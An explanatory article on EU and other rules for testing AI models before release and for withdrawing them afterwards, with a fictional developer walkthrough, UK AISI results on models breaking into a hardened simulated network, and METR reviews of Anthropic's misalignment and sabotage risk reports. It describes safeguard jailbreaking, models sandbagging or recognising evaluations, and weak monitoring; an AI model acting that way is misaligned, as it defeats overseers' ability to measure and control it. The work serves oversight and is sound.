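# Pre-release evaluation duties and market-withdrawal powers for general-purpose AI models

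## What is regulated, and the words the law uses

Pre-release evaluation duties legally require AI developers to test a model before they offer it to the public. Market-withdrawal powers let a public authority limit who may have a model, or stop its supply, once it is available. Both are new to AI, and the European Union is one of the few places that have both. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out this timetable. The US Congress has enacted neither for AI, but in June 2026 the US government used an export-control order that led to two models going offline. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, opens with this episode. China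 requires tests before launch, and regulators in several other countries have blocked foreign chatbots.

### The model and its provider

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. ChatGPT is a product with a model inside it, and other firms can build the same model into a search engine or a customer helpline. The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for products and models. It calls the finished product an AI system, and its rules for systems depend on what people use them for. Its rules for models apply regardless of the eventual use, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains.

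Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines use a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models qualify without meeting both criteria, and others meet both without qualifying. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, generates text and may have taken 10^24 operations to train, but it falls outside the definition because it performs only one task.

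For the most capable of these models, the Act adds the term "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm specific to models at or beyond the state of the art. The Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that people can no longer control.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in a territory for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Free chatbots count as well as paid ones. A developer that uploads its model to another firm's download site remains the provider and is legally responsible for the model, even though the site's operator is the one that can take the file down.

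### How a model reaches its users

Most people use a model through an app or a website. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the user's phone or browser only sends questions and shows answers. An authority that wants to end this access can target the app store listing, the web address, which internet providers can block, or the user accounts, which the developer can close.

Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Each customer identifies itself with a key, which the provider can cancel. Blocking the provider's public website may not stop this access, because end users may be typing into a bank's or a shop's own page and may not know whose model they are using.

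Cloud companies also resell models, running them in their own data centres and selling access to their own customers. An order therefore has to reach the reseller, either directly or through its contract with the developer. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), European authorities that must ensure the withdrawal or recall of an AI system can ask online service providers or other third parties to restrict access to the APIs behind it.

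Whoever hosts a model can restrict it without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the host's options into five kinds: blocking particular users, capping how often anyone may use the model, removing or filtering a capability, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. It matches the measure to the danger, with output filters for a model that could provide designs for a biological weapon and usage caps to slow mass-produced misinformation.

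None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. An authority can have the download page removed, but copies already downloaded keep working. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer that hosts its model can do after release (monitor use, revoke access, update the safeguards, discontinue the model) and notes that it can do none of these for downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove its safety training and share the modified model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

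Many models are available through several of these routes at once, and the Commission's guidelines list others, including a copy installed on a customer's own machines. An order that covers only the app leaves the model available through the other routes.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

The idea behind the European rules comes from the law on ordinary goods, under which a maker assesses its product before selling it and an authority can step in later if the product proves dangerous. For consumer goods in general, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks internally before putting it on the market, record the analysis in technical documentation, and keep that documentation available to the authorities for ten years. For many goods, no official checks the product first. The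 European Union's guide for businesses, *Conformity assessment*, explains that some makers assess their products themselves, while others must use a notified body, an outside organisation designated by an EU country. Meeting a recognised standard creates a presumption that the product is safe, but authorities can still act on evidence of danger.

An authority can take three main measures. The table shows how each applies to a child's folding high chair that sometimes collapses, and to a language model that turns out to give usable help with breaking into computers.

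| Measure | The high chair | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction: a limit on who may have the product, in what form or on what conditions | Shops may sell it only with an extra locking pin | The provider may offer it only to vetted security firms, or only with a filter on hacking requests |
| Withdrawal: an end to further supply | The maker stops deliveries and shops clear their shelves | The provider stops offering it and takes down any download page |
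| Recall: removal from those who already have it | Parents send their chairs back | The provider disables it for existing customers, and firms with a copy delete theirs |

The analogy is weakest in the distinction between the last two rows. A parent who already has the chair can keep using it after deliveries stop, until someone asks for it back. The user of a hosted model has only access, so a provider that stops supplying answers also ends the use. Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and counts "disabling the use" of a system as a recall, but it does not define either term for models. The Commission may still request all three measures for a model under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act. The Act therefore leaves open how far an order to "withdraw" a model served by API would affect existing contracts.

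A restriction on some users can also cut off all users if the provider cannot tell who is permitted. The US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the net effect was to disable both models for all customers.

### The developer's country and the users' country

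Two kinds of authority can issue such orders. The home authority is located where the developer is based, so the company's managers and offices, and often its servers, are within its jurisdiction. The host authority is located where the users are, and its main leverage is control over access to its market.

The June 2026 order came from a home authority. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order cut off customers in every country, though only one government had acted. A regulator that blocks a foreign chatbot in its own territory is a host authority, and the chatbot still works elsewhere.

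Authorities have long dealt with foreign makers of physical goods by holding someone in their own jurisdiction responsible. A high chair from outside the EU normally has an importer, a person or firm established in the Union, who must make sure that the maker has carried out its assessment. The European Union's *General product compliance* sets out this duty. A model served over the internet has no such intermediary at the border, and the AI Act defines an importer only for AI systems.

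The Act's duties for models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider from outside the EU must generally first appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to deal with the authorities on its behalf. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the distribution and use of its model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, although it may know much less than the developer about how the model was made.

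### Four designs of pre-release rule

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before making it available. Governments have arranged it in four ways, which differ in who does the testing and whether the developer has to wait for the result before releasing the model.

Under a state approval system, a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as templates, and considers three points at which a licence could be required for AI: before training, before releasing weights, and before opening an API. China comes closest to this design, requiring chatbots to be tested and registered before they open to the public.

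Under a system of supervised self-assessment, the provider must evaluate its own model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and document what it did. An authority can examine the work and penalise the provider for doing it badly, but the provider does not need a permit to launch. The European Union uses this system for models with systemic risk, supervised by the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

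California relies on developers publishing a safety plan that describes how they test for severe dangers and what they will do about them. A developer that departs from its plan faces penalties. Such a law leaves much of the plan's content to the developer, and its force depends on how specific the plan is and whether anyone checks.

In testing by agreement, a government body examines a model before release with the developer's consent. The US federal government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers may see more than a regulator who only reads documents, but the developer has no legal duty to take part and can decline or withdraw.

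A rule about testing does not by itself include a power to stop a model. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping. He reads US state laws on AI as imposing duties to report, assess or disclose, but giving nobody the power to interrupt a system in operation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades governance capacity, likewise lists approval or filing before deployment separately from arrangements for suspension or withdrawal. Conversely, the US order of June 2026 imposed a stop with no general duty to test behind it.

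### Training compute

Lawmakers also have to decide which models are powerful enough to deserve the heavier duties, preferably before anyone has used them. The usual yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, for instance. For a common type of language model, a large "dense" one in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, the estimate is simple:

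C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines accept an error of 30 per cent either way, and even the lower end of that margin, about 2.5 × 10^25, is above the threshold.

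Developers can instead estimate compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The guidelines give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

Compute is convenient because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a developer can estimate before training ends. But the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one less than a sixth of its size exceeded it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on far more text. Better training methods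 also produce more capable models with the same compute, so Toh and Jain would use compute to set a minimum level of control and tests of dangerous capabilities to determine the rest. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method known as distillation, but the guidelines do not require them to count the compute used to train the large model.

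## The European Union: what providers must evaluate before release

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but the providers decide whether to release them. The Commission can later demand evidence, impose fines or order changes.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows the duties for models with systemic risk in their original wording.

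### Which models the duties cover

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The article does not prescribe any tests. The provider must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

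The rule-of-thumb threshold for these duties is 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The duty to evaluate begins at a much higher level, with models that have systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission cites a 2024 estimate that such training costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's test results, the number of its users and the tools it can operate. It can change the threshold too, as training methods and hardware improve.

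For example, Aubrac AI, a fictional company in Lyon, plans to train a model called Heron with 500 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens of text. By the formula for dense models, the training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost five times the threshold. Management approves the plan on 1 March 2027.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well before training starts, so Aubrac knows on 1 March that Heron will meet the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, months before it has a finished model to test.

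Aubrac may argue in the notice that Heron, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for instance because it is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying once it informs the company. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that delays its evaluation while waiting for an answer risks breaching them. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

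Open-source developers have a partial exemption. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, need not prepare the documentation for authorities and product makers. According to the European Commission, the licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model "without monetisation". The provider must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Aubrac would have the same duties for Heron even if it published the weights. It might also have to do more of the work before release, because a provider can do little about a model's risks once others have downloaded it.

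The Commission treats a company that retrains another developer's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Heron, that threshold would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A company that exceeds the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Because the test measures only compute, a company that stripped out Heron's safety training with a small amount of compute would not count as a provider, even though it had made the model more dangerous.

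### Where the duty to test before release comes from

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
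- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

Article 55 does not state that any of this must happen before release. The timing comes from *Recital 114* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, which calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals explain a law's purpose, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they do not create duties by themselves.

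The European Commission holds that some duties apply during development, even though Article 2(8) generally exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market. It points out that Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and it expects providers to start talking to the AI Office early in development.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", but it binds only the companies that choose to follow it. For other providers, the duty to test before release depends on interpreting Article 55 in light of its recital. That interpretation is strong, because a provider that launched an untested model would have no evaluation to show when its EU duties began.

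### Planning and early tests

Aubrac signs the Code. The company's first task is to write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits the risks of its models. In it, Aubrac must set out the capability levels at which it will add safeguards, estimate when its models will reach the next level, and state whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a say in release decisions.

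The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Aubrac notifies the Commission on 8 March, so it must approve the framework by 5 April, and the AI Office has the document by 12 April. The AI Office can then see what Aubrac counts as too dangerous, though there are no results for Heron yet.

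During training, signatories run quicker tests at points they choose, such as a date or an amount of compute. Aubrac gives Heron automated tests in biology and hacking after each quarter of the training run. If the scores jump, Aubrac has to investigate further or do the full assessment sooner.

### The risks and the tests

The full assessment begins with a list of risks. Four are on it for every model:

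- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups of people or of important decision-makers

The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. For each risk on its list, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one of Aubrac's scenarios, a criminal gang uses Heron to break into hospital networks.

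The company then tests the model against the scenarios. Samwald and colleagues let the company choose its methods and give examples, including sets of questions, practical tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, and "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Part of the testing must be open-ended, to find abilities that nobody thought to look for.

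A model can fail a test because the testers used it badly, so the Code requires testers to draw out its full abilities. They must put in at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario would, and give the model the tools it will have in real use. They must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. The testers need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, as well as enough computing power and time. For most risks, the Code suggests at least 20 business days.

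Aubrac tests Heron from 2 to 27 August. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network without human help. The company must then evaluate how well the safeguards work, including against people trying to get round them.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff to test their models. These evaluators must be independent of the signatory in their finances, management and operations. The signatory chooses them, gives them the access and time they need, and may not store or analyse their inputs to the model without their permission.

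One of the two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, called the reference model. It applies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and nothing else known about the new model suggests a material increase in risk. A slimmed-down version of an existing model might qualify. Any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, provided that the provider knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Heron is much more capable than Aubrac's older models, so this exception does not cover it.

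The other exception applies when the provider looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The search must start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the shortage does not block the release, but the provider must count the missing outside tests as an added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Aubrac finds a firm that specialises in hacking tests. Within two days, the firm's staff have used prompts to get past Heron's filter and obtain a working attack.

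Outside testing continues after release. A signatory must give independent researchers free access to the model's most capable released version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules on responsible testing. It generally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

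### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set in their own framework. For each of the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and users can defeat safeguards.

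Aubrac's framework has a tier for models that can break into a defended network unaided. The company accepts the risk of such a model only if skilled attackers cannot get past its safeguards, and the outside firm has just shown that they can. The Code then requires Aubrac to hold Heron back or restrict it, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company cancels a launch planned for early September. It trains Heron to refuse more hacking requests and allows the rest only from security firms whose identity it has checked. The outside evaluators try again to get past the safeguards and fail. On 24 September the board finds the risk acceptable and sets the launch for 1 October.

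Aubrac does not need approval from the AI Office. A company with a less strict framework could have launched the same model in September and also been following its own criteria, but it would still have had to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

### The Model Report and when it arrives

The justification goes into a Safety and Security Model Report, which must explain in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would change that. The report contains the test results, a description of the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the provider includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples can reveal a badly run test that a summary score might hide.

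Under the Code, the provider must create the report before release, but it need only give the AI Office access "by the time" it places the model on the market, which can mean the same day. The provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. Aubrac could therefore launch Heron on Friday 1 October and deliver the complete test results on 22 October, when the model might already have millions of users. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a stricter deadline than the Code's, with the report due at the AI Office before release.

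Aubrac must also keep the report current. If it changes Heron in a way that undermines the case that the model is safe, such as by giving it powerful new tools, it must redo the assessment before offering the new version. For its most capable models, it must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Signatories must publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out commercial secrets.

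The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Aubrac would have two days to report that Heron had played a part in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement or has good reason to suspect it.

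The Code also specifies the cybersecurity duty. A signatory must protect its model's weights against theft, at a minimum by its own insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros to spend. The duty ends if the signatory publishes the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

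### Who has signed, and what the others must show

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter may never apply to them because it covers only models with systemic risk.

| Position | Companies |
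|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | All Chinese developers of well-known models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba |

Before the duties took effect, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. It argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had chosen the wrong course on AI (Euronews, 2025). xAI did not sign the parts on transparency and copyright, which it criticized as "overreach", according to TechInformed. But it has accepted the same commitments as OpenAI and Google on evaluating dangerous models.

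A company that has not signed the Code still has all the duties in Article 55. It must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means", which the Act does not describe, and the Commission judges whether those means are good enough. In guidance from before the final Code, the Commission expected measures that are "adequate, effective, and proportionate" and that may include reports to the AI Office. Meta, for example, could use its own risk assessment method, but it would have to justify the method as well as present the results.

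The AI Office can consider a company's adherence to the Code when it monitors compliance, and the Commission can do so when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing the Code does not prove compliance, and according to its text, even following it is not "conclusive evidence". Only a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, would give providers a legal presumption that they comply.

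In the first year, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, while models released on or after that date must comply from release. A company can therefore be bound by the duties for its newest model but not yet for an older one that is still widely used.

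### Objections and replies

Much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "state of the art". Its glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which does little to settle whether a particular test was enough. Samwald and colleagues answer that the field moves too fast for fixed rules, and ask that the text be read in light of its purpose. A fixed list of tests would indeed have aged quickly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Even so, providers have little beyond their conversations with the AI Office to tell them in advance whether an assessment will satisfy the Commission. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European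 Commission describes these conversations, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", as its first choice for checking compliance, with formal powers in reserve.

The provider also assesses its own model. It writes the criteria, chooses the outside evaluators and makes the release decision, and it loses money for every week of delay. As safeguards, the Code requires it to hand over raw samples and the evaluators' own reports, to make staff outside the product teams responsible for monitoring risk, and not to punish employees who take concerns about systemic risks to the authorities. The Commission can also ask for access to a model to run its own tests. These checks make it harder to hide a bad assessment, but they mostly operate after launch, because the AI Office may see the results for the first time on release day. Discovering a problem that late may be tolerable for a hosted model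 like Heron, since the company can still switch it off. The case for earlier outside review is much stronger for an open-weight model, because copies will already have spread.

Companies and the US government have objected to the burden. Meta's complaint about innovation concerned the whole Code, and Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and in line with their needs, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission also says that signing involves less paperwork for a company than proving compliance another way.

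The burden falls mainly on developers that can already spend tens of millions of euros on a training run, and smaller companies may file less detailed reports. Some of the work also serves more than one law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the Code but also on California's law for frontier developers. The hardest burden to avoid is the delay. Four weeks of testing, and another four if the first round goes badly, is a long time for a company whose competitors may be about to release their own model.

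## What pre-release tests have shown and missed

Weeks of testing are worth the delay only if the results can support a decision to release, restrict or withdraw a model. The evaluations of 2026 gave clear evidence that some models had dangerous abilities, but much weaker evidence that a model lacked such an ability or would behave as well in use as it had in the test.

### A break-in with the safeguards off

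On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a test of whether AI models could break into a well-defended company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, was a cyber range, a simulation built for practising attacks. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. In April a model had become the first to complete an older AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

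The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its research systems separate from its other systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the company's defences, including signed or encrypted internal traffic, protective software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, but without an account on that network. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance.

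| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, because a model that succeeded in 78 per cent of its attempts would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

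Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router setup error also let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

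A real security team might well notice an intruder during the 15 hours that a typical run took. Zero Energy was also small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. On the other hand, a real attacker could trick employees or look for forgotten old machines, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI added that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve the results. The test therefore shows that these models can work out and complete a long attack on a hardened network by themselves, but not how often they would succeed against a company that was watching for intruders.

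OpenAI uses its own scale when deciding whether to release a model. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. OpenAI released both models anyway, with safeguards, so the case for release depends on those safeguards, which AISI had switched off for its tests.

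OpenAI separately tested how often its models refuse attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk. An authority deciding whether to restrict the model would need measurements of both its capability and its safeguards, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous in public use than a weaker one with poor safeguards.

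### Why a clean result proves less

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. It concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The same model succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy. The findings are compatible because the targets differed, and Zero Energy had a faulty router and a missing protection. But an official who had read only Irregular's assessment could easily have concluded that a hardened network was safe from this model.

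Irregular's scores also show that an easy test can hide a large difference between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent on Irregular's shorter exercises in attacking simulated networks, but on Zero Energy one model always succeeded and the other never did.

A single success shows that a model can do something, but a failure can have many causes, including too little time, unsuitable tools and badly written instructions. Even repeated failures leave room for doubt, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has about a 7 per cent chance of failing twelve times in a row (0.8^12 ≈ 0.07). An attacker who can pay for twelve attempts with that model has about a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95 per cent confident that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.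 At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, this would cost about $500,000 for one simulated network.

The result also applies only to the model as tested. Software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work for days can let it succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail, and developers keep improving this software after release. The EU's Code of Practice requires a new assessment when a provider gives its model powerful new tools, but customers also build their own tools, which the provider may never see. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy was 61 per cent lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, so an attack judged too expensive to worry about with one version may be affordable with the next.

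Short access periods make these problems worse. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days in mid-November before its release, while the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Four days were enough to find the ability, because the model typically needed less than one, but they would have been far too few to investigate a failure. If the model had been as slow as GPT-6 Astra, a tester who adjusted the set-up after each attempt would have had time for about two attempts.

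### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A developer also has to assess whether its model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. This is harder to test for than hacking, because a misaligned model might behave well until it had an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

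In October the testing nonprofit METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the models' alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards.

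They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A finding that a model is safe mainly because it cannot do enough damage is weak evidence about the next model, because capabilities are growing quickly. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, or grow about tenfold in a year. As models improve, the case for releasing them has to depend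 more on evidence about their aims and safeguards, and METR found the report weakest on that evidence.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no pre-release test can provide. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. It found the company's evidence for this inadequate, but later evidence supported the conclusion.

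By November, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk from these models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about this, a regulator cannot assume that the precautions tied to such a threshold will start on time.

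In Anthropic's defense, METR accepted its main conclusion each time. But a developer can correctly conclude that a risk is low without having evidence that would have revealed a high one, and a release rule has to work whether the risk is low or high.

### Models that recognise a test

These inferences also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption may fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026).

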